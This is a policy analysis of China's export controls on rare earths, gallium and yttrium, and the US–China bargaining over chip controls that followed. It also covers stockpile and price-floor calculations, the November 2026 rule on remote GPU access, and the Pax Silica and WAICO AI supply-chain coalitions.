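The Oklahoma magnet plant already has more than 100 employees, and USA Rare Earth (2026) says it could start filling orders in the second quarter. But the world makes over 200,000 tonnes of these magnets a year, so 1,200 tonnes would be well under 1 per cent of that. *Lynas partners with JS Link for Malaysian rare earth magnet factory* (Mishra, 2026) describes an agreement that is still only a partnership to develop a plant.

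### What slows new supply

Most of these minerals are by-products, so their own price rarely decides whether anyone produces them. Chinese supply of gallium is the easiest to replace. The Wagerup plant will extract gallium from liquid that the alumina refinery already circulates, without a new mine and with only about 20 permanent staff, according to Australian Mining's *MCA hails Wagerup gallium FID as 'significant step forward'*. Its 100 tonnes a year would be about a tenth of world supply, but more than 60 per cent of China's net exports of gallium metal in 2022, which were 159 tonnes.

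Yttrium is harder to replace because nobody opens a mine for it. Mines produced ore containing 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of yttrium oxide in 2025, while Japan imported yttrium at a rate of roughly 1,300 tonnes a year before its shortage. Ore is therefore plentiful, and the constraint is separation. The consultancy CRU, cited by Wang, estimates that China has about 99 per cent of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

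Price deters private investors more than any other obstacle. Suppose a new plant needs $40 a kilogram to cover the cost of making yttrium oxide. It would be very profitable at the European price of $1,150, but yttrium oxide costs about $9 inside China. If MOFCOM began to approve every export application, the European price would fall towards the Chinese one and the plant would lose about $30 on each kilogram. The investor would be betting for ten or fifteen years that Chinese officials will keep restricting exports, a policy they can change at short notice. Something similar happened to Molycorp, which reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California after the 2010 price spike and went bankrupt in 2015 after prices had fallen back.

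New producers also start with high costs. USA Rare Earth had $3 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $22.9 million producing what it sold, according to Asianet Newsable's *USAR Stock Drops Overnight As Loss Widens*.

Permits can delay even an experienced company with customers waiting. In June 2026 Malaysia's environment department rejected the impact assessment for Lynas's expansion at Gebeng without giving a reason (Morden 2026, *DOE rejects Lynas EIA for Gebeng plant expansion*). Malaysia had renewed the plant's operating licence for ten years in March, on condition that within five years Lynas stop all work that produces radioactive waste (Malay Mail 2026, *Lynas expands rare earth output in Malaysia with early samarium oxide production*). In July Lynas disclosed that its heavy rare-earth project was over budget. Lack of money probably isn't the problem, because quarterly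 revenue was up 70 per cent on the year before (Gao 2026, *Lynas says Malaysia heavy rare earth project has gone over budget*).

China's technology controls add to the delay. The October 2025 rules on separation equipment and know-how are on hold, but those rules didn't include the earlier control on gallium-recovery resin. China's June 2026 listing of MP Materials and USA Rare Earth bars the two companies from receiving any controlled Chinese equipment. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to restrict more of the technology that foreign competitors need.

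How much this matters depends on the technology. Lynas and Solvay separate rare earths with their own methods, so the know-how exists outside China, but few people have it. MP Materials is suing USA Rare Earth, alleging that it hired away at least eight key employees and took a secret method for adding heavy rare earths to magnets, which MP's scientists had worked on for years. USA Rare Earth denies this and says others could work out the method independently, according to Investing News Network's *USA Rare Earth Extracts Key Dysprosium from Recycled Scrap* (2026). Whoever is right, the lawsuit suggests that people with these skills are hard to find.

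### Price floors

A price floor guarantees a producer a minimum price, even when the market price is lower. Lynas has one from its Japanese buyer, JARE, a joint venture of JOGMEC and Sojitz. According to Investing News Network's *Lynas Extends Japan Rare Earths Deal to 2038, Renews Malaysia License*, JARE buys 5,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium a year for at least $110 a kilogram under a deal that runs to 2038. For every $10 a kilogram that the market price falls below the floor, Lynas collects $50 million a year more than it would by selling that amount at the market price.

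When the price goes above $150, JARE gets 30 per cent of the excess, up to $10 million a year. On 5,000 tonnes, it reaches that limit at about $157, and Lynas keeps everything above that. So JARE takes most of the risk of low prices and gets little from high ones, but in return it has a claim on scarce material. Lynas will make 75 per cent of its heavy rare-earth oxides available to Japan, as Caixin Global (2026) also reports, and JARE has committed to buying half.

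The American contract for Serra Verde's output sets floors of $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, $575 for dysprosium and $2,050 for terbium. Dysprosium cost around $3,500 in Europe in September 2026. According to published estimates, it costs about 16 to 20 times as much outside China as inside, which implies a Chinese price of roughly $175 to $215. The $575 floor is far below the European price and well above the Chinese one, so it will matter only if China starts exporting freely again.

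That contract sets no price floor for yttrium. Wang attributes this to commercial caution, because magnets have steady long-term demand while yttrium's high price comes from the shortage. But a floor for yttrium would be cheap. If a government guaranteed the imaginary plant its $40 a kilogram on 900 tonnes a year, and the market price fell to $9, it would pay about $28 million a year, compared with the $1.6 billion in grants and loans that the United States has offered USA Rare Earth.

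A more serious objection to price floors, raised by Rhodium Group, is that they make minerals more expensive for the factories that use them. In February 2026 Washington hosted 54 countries to discuss a price floor enforced by tariffs. Members would tax cheap Chinese material until it cost as much as their own. A magnet maker inside the scheme would then pay more for minerals than its competitors in China or Vietnam and lose customers, so its government would have to put tariffs on magnets too. Motor makers would then face the same problem. Tariffs can't help a member's company when it sells to a country outside the scheme. Members might end up importing motors from China even if they buy their minerals at home.

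The harm a price floor does depends on the product. A neodymium magnet is about 30 per cent rare earth by weight, so paying $110 a kilogram for neodymium oxide instead of $73, the average price in 2025, adds roughly $11 to the cost of a kilogram of magnets. That could wipe out the profit of a magnet maker with thin margins. An electric car needs a kilogram or two of magnets, so the carmaker would pay perhaps $20 more per car and hardly notice. Rhodium's example of European carmakers is therefore stronger for battery minerals, which a car contains in much larger amounts. Chipmakers would be affected least, since even a hundredfold rise in the price of yttrium adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of an advanced wafer.

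The design of the price support also determines who bears the cost. At Serra Verde, a US government-funded company pays the floor price and can resell at the market price, leaving taxpayers with the loss. A tariff puts the cost on manufacturers, which is what Rhodium objects to. The Japanese contract falls between the two, because JARE must decide how much of the extra cost to pass on to magnet makers.

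### The time test

Stockpiles can provide supply in the years before a new plant opens. Japan has held rare earths in reserve since the 2010 package, and JOGMEC has been adding to them, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026). In June 2026, the G7 countries also planned closer cooperation on stockpiling, according to TechRepublic's *G7 Critical Minerals Push Targets AI and Chip Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

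The stock a country needs is its monthly shortfall multiplied by the number of months until new supply arrives. Japan's yttrium oxide imports fell by about 70 per cent to 294 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, or from about 109 tonnes a month to 33, a monthly shortfall of 76 tonnes.

The earliest date that Sojitz gave is nine months after October 2026, the start of 2028 is fifteen months after, and the end of 2028 is twenty-seven months after. The table shows how much stock Japan would have needed in October 2026 to last until each date, both if its buyers used as much as before and if they cut back.

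| Cut in Japanese use | Monthly shortfall | Stock to reach July 2027 | Stock to reach January 2028 | Stock to reach end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 t | 690 t | 1,140 t | 2,060 t |
| 30% | 44 t | 390 t | 650 t | 1,180 t |
| 50% | 22 t | 200 t | 330 t | 590 t |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 30 per cent cut in use reduces the stock needed by more than 40 per cent, because the imports that still arrive cover a larger share of the remaining use. If the Financial Times was right that Japan had only months of stock left, and that meant six months at the old rate of use, or about 460 tonnes, a 30 per cent cut would make the stock last until August 2027. That is long enough to reach Sojitz's earliest date but not Lynas's. A 50 per cent cut would make it last until the middle of 2028.

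Companies can ration quickly, by turning away small customers or dropping less profitable products. Substitution takes longer, because customers have to test each new coating. Japan took more than a decade to halve its overall use of rare earths. A 50 per cent cut in yttrium within a year would mostly mean making fewer coatings.

The shortfall is uncertain in both directions. *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), a Global Times article citing Japanese figures, reports that Japan imported 204 tonnes of yttrium in the first half of 2026, down 74 per cent from a year earlier. If those figures count the same goods, Japan imported about 785 tonnes in the first half of 2025 and only about 195 in the following three months. Some of the imports in the first half of 2025 were probably stockbuilding around the April controls. If real use is closer to the later rate of 65 tonnes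 a month, the shortfall is only 32 tonnes a month, and less than 500 tonnes would cover it until 2028.

But the 33 tonnes that still arrive each month may not be safe. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* reports that China's total yttrium exports fell by only 26 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, to 934 tonnes. Only 18 tonnes went to Japan, so exports to everyone else rose from about 375 tonnes to 916. Sales to South Korea, where Japanese buyers found some of their replacement supply, were among those that grew. If part of that supply is Chinese yttrium resold through South Korea, MOFCOM could cut it off too. The shortfall would then approach the full 109 tonnes a month, and Japan would need about 1,600 tonnes to last until January 2028.

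Lynas would also have to send Japan more than 900 tonnes of yttrium a year to close a gap of 76 tonnes a month. If Japan gets 75 per cent of the plant's output, the plant would have to make about 1,200 tonnes a year, roughly a tenth of the yttrium mined worldwide in 2025. A plant that opens in 2028 is unlikely to run at that rate in its first months, so Japan would keep drawing down its stock after the plant opened.

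Advanced chip factories are much easier to supply than Japan as a whole. At a rough estimate of 40 grams of yttrium oxide per wafer, making a million advanced wafers a year takes about 3 tonnes a month, a tenth of what Japan still imports. If the government gave those factories priority, they would need no stockpile as long as imports stayed at their current level. If they actually use ten times as much, they would need all of Japan's imports, leaving none for jet engines.

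In January 2025, before the controls, yttrium oxide cost about $6 a kilogram in Europe. At that price, a stockpile of the 1,140 tonnes Japan needs to last until 2028 at its old rate of use would have cost about $7 million. At the November 2026 price it would cost $1.3 billion, if that much were for sale.

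## What has China gained from this leverage, and what limits it?

China has used its mineral controls to win lower American tariffs and the reversal of several American restrictions on chips. But Washington had imposed most of those restrictions during the same dispute, so on chips China largely recovered what it had at the start of 2025. Washington tightened its chip rules again in November 2026, during the truce. China responded with warnings but left its ban on mineral sales to the United States suspended.

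### The bargaining since spring 2025

By mid-April 2025 President Trump had added 145 per cent tariffs to Chinese goods, and China had added 125 per cent tariffs to American ones. China had also begun requiring licences to export seven rare earths. The two governments have since made a series of deals.

| Round | What Washington gave | What Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | Cut its added tariffs to 30 per cent | Cut its own to 10 per cent; promised to suspend other countermeasures taken since 2 April |
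| London, June 2025 | Lifted new curbs on chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane | Promised to approve rare-earth licences for civilian buyers |
| Busan, October 2025 | Cut tariffs by another 10 points; suspended port fees and its rule on half-owned subsidiaries for a year | Suspended the October rare-earth package, the gallium and germanium ban and its own port fees for a year; promised to buy soybeans and end investigations of American chip firms |
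| Washington, September 2026 | Extended the truce to 10 January 2027; lower tariffs on some goods | The same |
| November 2026 | Kept 178 kinds of product exempt from older tariffs until January | Kept its 24 per cent tariff, port fees and October package on hold until 10 January, and the mineral ban until 27 January |

The Geneva deal nearly collapsed within weeks because the two sides read it differently. American negotiators expected rare earths to flow freely again. But China's licensing applied to every country, so Beijing could say that it wasn't a countermeasure against the United States. Licences came slowly, car plants began to halt production, and in late May Washington cut off exports to China of the software, engine parts and ethane. The London talks reversed those cutoffs. According to press reports, China limited its licences for American manufacturers to six months, so it could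 apply the same pressure again.

At Busan, too, each side mostly suspended the measures it had just added. Trump also dropped a threat of another 100 per cent tariff. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says China's controls helped make Washington back down in 2025, and the order of events supports that.

China has since delivered only part of what it promised. It is on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026, but has made only a fraction of the other promised farm purchases, and rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned to fulfil promises step by step. Delivering in stages leaves China with something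 to withhold if the other side changes its mind.

The September 2026 truce extension came out of talks that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said were held to see whether the two sides could do "a bigger deal", though he did not commit to finishing one by January (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). The year's summits had already produced a joint Board of Trade and a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

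By November Washington had less to offer on tariffs because the Supreme Court had overturned Trump's emergency tariffs earlier in the year, including the 24 per cent he had agreed to suspend. The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026) reports that Beijing kept a 10 per cent tariff on American goods and warned that it might adjust its countermeasures if Washington replaced the overturned tariffs. The 178 exemptions, which the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala describes, were a smaller concession. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners, including 20 per cent on China, VOA reports. News reports on the November extension dealt mostly with tariffs, port fees and minerals, so it is unclear whether Washington also kept its rule on half-owned subsidiaries suspended.

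### Which chip controls moved, and why?

| American control on sales to China | Imposed | What happened next | Evidence of a link to minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 accelerator | April 2025 | Washington agreed to license sales in July 2025 | Fairly strong |
| Chip-design software | May 2025 | Lifted in July 2025 | Strong |
| Firms at least half-owned by blacklisted companies | September 2025 | Suspended in November 2025 | Strong |
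| Nvidia's H200 accelerator | 2023 | Sales allowed from January 2026, with a 25 per cent tariff | Weak |
| Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators | 2023 | Still barred in November 2026 | None |

The clearest swap was rare earths for chip-design software, which Chinese engineers need to lay out advanced chips. During the London talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had imposed measures when rare earths weren't arriving and would lift them as shipments came in. Within a month, the software suppliers could sell to China again.

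It is less clear how much China's leverage helped restore sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to fit under the 2023 limits. Washington stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow it again in July. Lutnick then said the chip was part of the deal over magnets, but in June Bessent had told Congress that there was no swap of chips for rare earths. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had also lobbied Trump in person, and in August the government arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. China's leverage over minerals was probably one reason among several for the reversal. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, which suggests that Beijing valued it less than Washington supposed.

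Access to the H200 is China's only real gain beyond its position at the start of 2025, because it is a much stronger chip that Washington had never let China buy. It is also the concession with the least evidence of a link to minerals. Jacobs, in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*, describes an arrangement that the Trump administration negotiated with the chip companies, in which the US government collects a quarter of the chips' value when they pass through the United States on their way to China. Trump announced the arrangement less than six weeks after the Busan meeting, so improved relations may have helped. But Chinese customs officers then delayed or refused H200 shipments. It would be odd for Beijing to use mineral leverage to get a chip and then hold it at the border, although it may have wanted to choose which companies received any.

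According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has since suggested that China could buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. By that reasoning, China would get American chips as they age, whether or not it restricts minerals. No round of negotiations has publicly loosened the controls on advanced chipmaking tools, and loosening them would do more for China's independence than any shipment of accelerators.

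Beijing may have gained more from rules that Washington did not issue, though unissued rules leave little evidence. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, a Bloomberg report, describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* cites American media reports that Trump put off tougher chip limits, and quotes him saying that nobody would want to "insult China" just before a visit. However, Bessent had complained about slow work at the Commerce Department, so diplomacy doesn't explain every delay.

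### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced accelerator can rent one abroad, in Malaysia for example, and send its work there over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a seller to have an American licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations a second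 by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750.

That is enough to run a respectable AI service but very little for training. In 2024 Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model. The same job would take more than four and a half years on 760 chips. A Chinese developer might rent smaller amounts at several sites, but the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, and splitting one training run between sites that don't share work this way would be impractical.

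The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre bought its accelerators for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI company above the threshold, it needs authorisation for the change, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sellers must therefore check who owns a data centre's customers. Sites that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

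The rule has some gaps. According to NDTV Profit, Chinese companies may still rent computing power inside the United States and may use chips abroad for systems that recommend videos or products. Officials will consider applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so approval is possible. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January and can still revise the rule. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) still described the rule as current on 3 December.

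How much the rule hurts China depends on enforcement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Washington is trying to close both channels, which together would have supplied about two-fifths of the total. BOL News, a minor outlet, reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the rule came out, but it doesn't name them.

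American politics explain the rule's timing better than China's actions on minerals do. Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, had resigned days earlier in a scandal that drew attention to suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips. He returned on 23 November, with Trump's help. Congress was criticising the Commerce Department for letting chips through. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, and Politico reported that Bessent, who also negotiates the truce, had pushed it through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it as closing a loophole.

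Beijing rejected that description. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), MOFCOM said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way". The published terms of the truce contain no American promise to stop issuing chip rules, so the complaint depends on the tacit understanding.

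The suspension of the mineral ban was due to expire a week later, and Beijing could have retaliated by letting the ban return. Instead MOFCOM extended the suspension to 27 January. That date falls after comments on the chip rule close and three weeks before existing data centres need licences. Two months may have been a convenient period, but the extension lets Beijing see what Washington does with the rule before deciding whether to restore the ban.

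### China's need for chips and tools

China has shown this restraint partly because it could lose more from a new round of chip restrictions than from waiting. It imported about $385 billion worth of chips in 2024, more than it spent on crude oil. It re-exports many of them inside Chinese phones and computers, so a general chip embargo would hurt its exports as well as its AI companies.

China's chip factories also depend on foreign machines. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, and Chinese factories use American and Japanese equipment for etching, coating and inspection. These machines need spare parts and often visits from the maker's engineers. Washington and its allies could cut off both, and Chinese factories would gradually lose output, much as chipmakers elsewhere would if they ran out of yttrium coatings. A yttrium shortage would also delay new etching machines,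 and the makers would probably supply TSMC and Samsung before Chinese customers.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing needs to stop controls from escalating and sees Trump as its best option. Reimposing China's mineral controls would weaken the American president most willing to make deals. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and members of both parties wanted harsher measures.

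Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that Beijing's priority is to wean China off the United States within two to three years. Investors drew the same conclusion when the rule came out. Shares in the Chinese AI developer MiniMax fell by as much as 6.5 per cent, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by up to 9 per cent. Beijing may have held up H200 imports for the same reason, accepting slower AI development for a while to secure customers for Chinese chip designers.

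### Lost sales, smugglers and too few inspectors

The sales that China gives up are small. Its net gallium exports in 2022 were worth about $43 million at the Chinese price of late 2023, while its total goods exports were more than $3 trillion a year. But its refiners are left with unsold metal and falling prices at home. Chinese factories that buy processed materials back from abroad can also lose, as may be happening to Mitsui Kinzoku's customers for yttrium coating powder.

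Smuggling is a bigger problem because the controls make it profitable. Yttrium oxide costs about 125 times as much in Europe as in China, and a tonne of it fits on a pallet. The more effectively MOFCOM restricts exports, the wider that price gap becomes and the more a smuggler can afford to pay a forwarder or a customs officer. Legal routes through other countries also remain open, and American gallium imports rose during China's ban on gallium sales to the United States.

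MOFCOM can stop resale abroad only if it knows where the material went. Rhodium Group found that China's extraterritorial measures have had limited effect so far because Beijing lacks qualified staff abroad to check end users, though it is working to fix this. The United States had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2024, but it can also rely on allied governments and on companies with a long habit of complying. In *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), the Carnegie Endowment doubted that China could match the American system soon. Licence applications partly make up for the shortage of inspectors because they show who buys what, which Carnegie saw as one use of the first rules in 2023.

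### Beijing's account

China's government presents its controls as a security measure and the American ones as coercion. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under MOFCOM, told Global Times that the controls safeguard national security and help prevent greater global instability, and that clear signals let companies prepare for changes in supply. He called the November extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The foreign ministry calls the American rule on rented chips "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

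Beijing's security argument has some merit. Gallium is used in military radar, the ban on sales to the American military has stayed in force, and the United States used export controls against Chinese chipmaking long before China licensed any gallium. But security concerns don't explain why Beijing would suspend restrictions on sales to American civilian buyers for two months at a time during negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment points out that China's Export Control Law also expressly allows countermeasures against countries that abuse export controls. And under the suspended Announcement 61, Beijing would have claimed the same kind of authority over foreign companies that it condemns.

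The American account has a similar weakness. Washington treats advanced chips as a threat to national security but allows some to be sold to China in return for a 25 per cent tariff imposed under a national security law.

### Does the leverage wear out?

The Carnegie Endowment argues that when China restricts mineral exports, it pushes other countries to find new sources, so this leverage could become obsolete over time. Beijing therefore has to choose materials whose loss hurts buyers without giving all of them a reason to act together.

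Since 2010, broader Chinese restrictions have generally provoked broader efforts to find other suppliers. When China restricted supplies to Japan alone, Japan diversified and American buyers hardly did. The October 2025 package threatened all buyers at once, and less than four months later 54 countries were in Washington discussing a price floor. A worldwide rule such as Announcement 61 therefore probably weakens China's leverage the most, because it provokes the most investment in other suppliers, while a quiet refusal to one buyer probably weakens it the least.

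Short extensions of the truce also suit Beijing. Because either side might end it every two months, private investors can't be sure high prices will last, and buyers still have to worry about supply. Price floors weaken this tactic, but the main ones so far don't cover yttrium.

American chip controls lose force in the same way. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Washington announced its intentions early but applied the controls piecemeal, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile and set up shell companies. Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs in ten months, and Wong's two to three years is the Chinese equivalent for chips. Both timelines look optimistic, because most yttrium projects are due late and China still has no commercial source of the most advanced lithography scanners. Beijing will have less to trade for chips if the United States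 closes its minerals gap first, while Washington will lose its best means of keeping minerals flowing if China closes its chip gap first.

### Japan without a truce

Japan's experience in 2010 shows what China's controls achieve when there is no bargain to end them. That September, Chinese rare earths stopped reaching Japanese importers, and within weeks prosecutors released the Chinese trawler captain they were holding, citing relations with China. Rare earths were only part of the pressure, and the concession did Japan little harm beyond embarrassment.

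In 2026 Beijing has wanted a much bigger concession. It imposed its ban after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi refused to withdraw her remarks about Taiwan. Japan has made no comparable concession in public, and MOFCOM would probably not have listed more Japanese organisations in June if Tokyo had satisfied it. Rhodium Group notes that Beijing also targeted TDK, one of Japan's main magnet makers, and sees a risk that China will use the controls to obstruct companies that could reduce dependence on it. According to BOL News, it was still unclear in late November whether Japan would get any of the relief the United States had received.

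Japan could retaliate, since its firms dominate polished wafers and several chemicals that Chinese chip factories need. But it depends on China for more goods than the United States does, and it has no recent tariffs or chip rules of the same size to trade away. The United States had many such measures, many of them only weeks or months old, and could withdraw them without giving up a long-held policy. If a Japanese prime minister retracted a statement about Taiwan under an embargo, she would be publicly changing her country's security policy and encouraging China to impose another embargo.

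Beijing may still count the Japanese case as a success if other governments have become more careful about what they say on Taiwan, though nobody can measure that from outside. The measurable effects are heavy costs to Japanese industry and the new mines, refineries and stockpiles that Japan is now paying for.

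## Can a compute coalition last without China?

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched without China in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, has already lasted a year. It has grown from seven signatories to 25, and none appears to have left. But it hasn't yet asked its members to do anything expensive, so its first year is weak evidence of how it would cope with a serious supply cut-off.

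Whether a compute coalition can last without China depends on what its members want from it. A coalition meant to secure supply can last if members share supplies with any member China cuts off, but they have not arranged to do this. A coalition that denies chips to China is more likely to break up over exceptions made by the United States than over minerals. A coalition that limits AI development needs China, mainly because China has its own AI developers and chips.

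### What Pax Silica's members have signed

The name Pax Silica combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound that refiners turn into silicon (The Korea Times, 2025). Its founding declaration commits signatories to, among other things, stable supplies for the AI industry and closer cooperation on chips and mineral refining, according to *Pax Silica*, a French-language report from the South Korean public broadcaster KBS World.

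| Date | New signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| February 2026 | India |
| By April 2026 | Sweden, Philippines |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, European Union |
| July 2026 | Italy |

The table names 22 of the 25 signatories that ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts by August. The June names come from Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Greece may have signed earlier, since *Pax Silica* (Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts, 2026), a study for the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, listed it in April. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, takes part without having signed.

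On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. These were the same ten countries that had joined the initiative by the end of February. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later. On 3 December Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still counted ten signatories.

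The declaration's full text, which Tulsa Today printed, calls for members to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports and power networks, and sensitive technology, including materials that would give hostile actors "undue economic leverage over the participants". It doesn't name China or any mineral, and it doesn't oblige anyone to stockpile, share or buy anything. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* reports that signatories agreed to share a list of high-priority technologies, but the declaration contains no such promise. It does provide for working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, including one on supply chains. Delegates discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM.

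### Money announced and money committed

Ten months after the launch, the Pax Silica Fund had $250 million in commitments, according to Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026), though many people had predicted it would be worth a trillion dollars. In December, Bureaucracy Times still called the $250 million "proposed". Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a commentary for the think tank ORF America, names SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates among the hoped-for investors.

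The Tribune's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods* reports that the United States has also promised $50 million for Pax Pass, a scheme to check and speed up AI-related cargo passing through Panama. (Bean gives $50 billion, which is probably a slip.) There is also a planned industrial zone in the Philippines and a training programme with Stanford University.

At the November 2026 price in Europe, $250 million would buy about 217 tonnes of yttrium oxide, less than three months of Japan's shortfall. Guaranteeing a minimum price for 900 tonnes a year would cost at most about $28 million a year, so the same money would last almost nine years.

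The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) proposes something similar, a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the minerals. It notes that members still depend on outsiders for raw minerals and that Washington is building its minerals trade bloc separately. The best example of members working together to replace Chinese supply is the gallium plant at Wagerup in Australia, which the American, Japanese and Australian governments support, but Bean doesn't list it among Pax Silica's results. Members seem able to cooperate on minerals when a project suits a few of them, with or without the larger group.

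Other critics doubt that the group will last. Bean told Business Standard that he wasn't convinced it had enough concrete projects to outlive the Trump administration. Syed Akbaruddin, a former Indian diplomat, said that India had received no money from the fund. Writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, the semiconductor executive Christopher Cytera complained of unclear entry criteria, vague commitments and the absence of Germany and Taiwan. Germany has since joined.

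### China's group and the American draft letter

On 16 July 2026, 29 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It will be based there and promote AI that is safe, fair and beneficial for all, according to Qazinform's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan.

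Kazakhstan had signed Pax Silica three weeks earlier. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, by Assel Bitabar, calls Kazakhstan the only country in both Pax Silica and WAICO. That may be wrong, because The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) lists Qatar among WAICO's founders, and Qatar is one of the ten countries that signed in San Francisco.

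Bitabar explains why a country like Kazakhstan would want both. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first opened late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. It also plans a data-centre site with 100,000 Nvidia accelerators. China supplies other parts of its AI system, and Kazakhstan wants a say in the rules that both powers are writing. So far neither group has asked Kazakhstan to give anything up.

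The State Department has considered changing that. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI in June, a wider group than Pax Silica's members. According to the version of the report in TechCentral, a South African news site, the letter says, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It tells partners they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't determine when Washington meant to send it. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, another WAICO member, were unimpressed, according to bne IntelliNews (2026).

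The letter could also worry America's closest allies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the letter never mentions China, so its wording could equally cover a joint project between allies such as Europe and Japan.

Washington's main threat is to withhold AI chips, but joining the coalition doesn't guarantee access to them. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. At about the same time, the United States released its rule on rented chips, which made Singapore one of five countries where most buyers of advanced chips now need an American licence. A government that faces the same licence requirements inside the coalition as outside it has less reason to give up WAICO to join.

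### Can members share a shortage?

China has already shown how it can divide a group of buyers. In May 2025 its magnet exports to India fell to their lowest level in five years. China then resumed them on condition that Indian companies certify they wouldn't re-export the magnets to the United States. Business Standard reports that the companies complied, which was sensible because refusing would have stopped their own production lines and done little for American buyers. India has since joined Pax Silica, but nothing in either declaration would stop an Indian company from signing the same certificate again.

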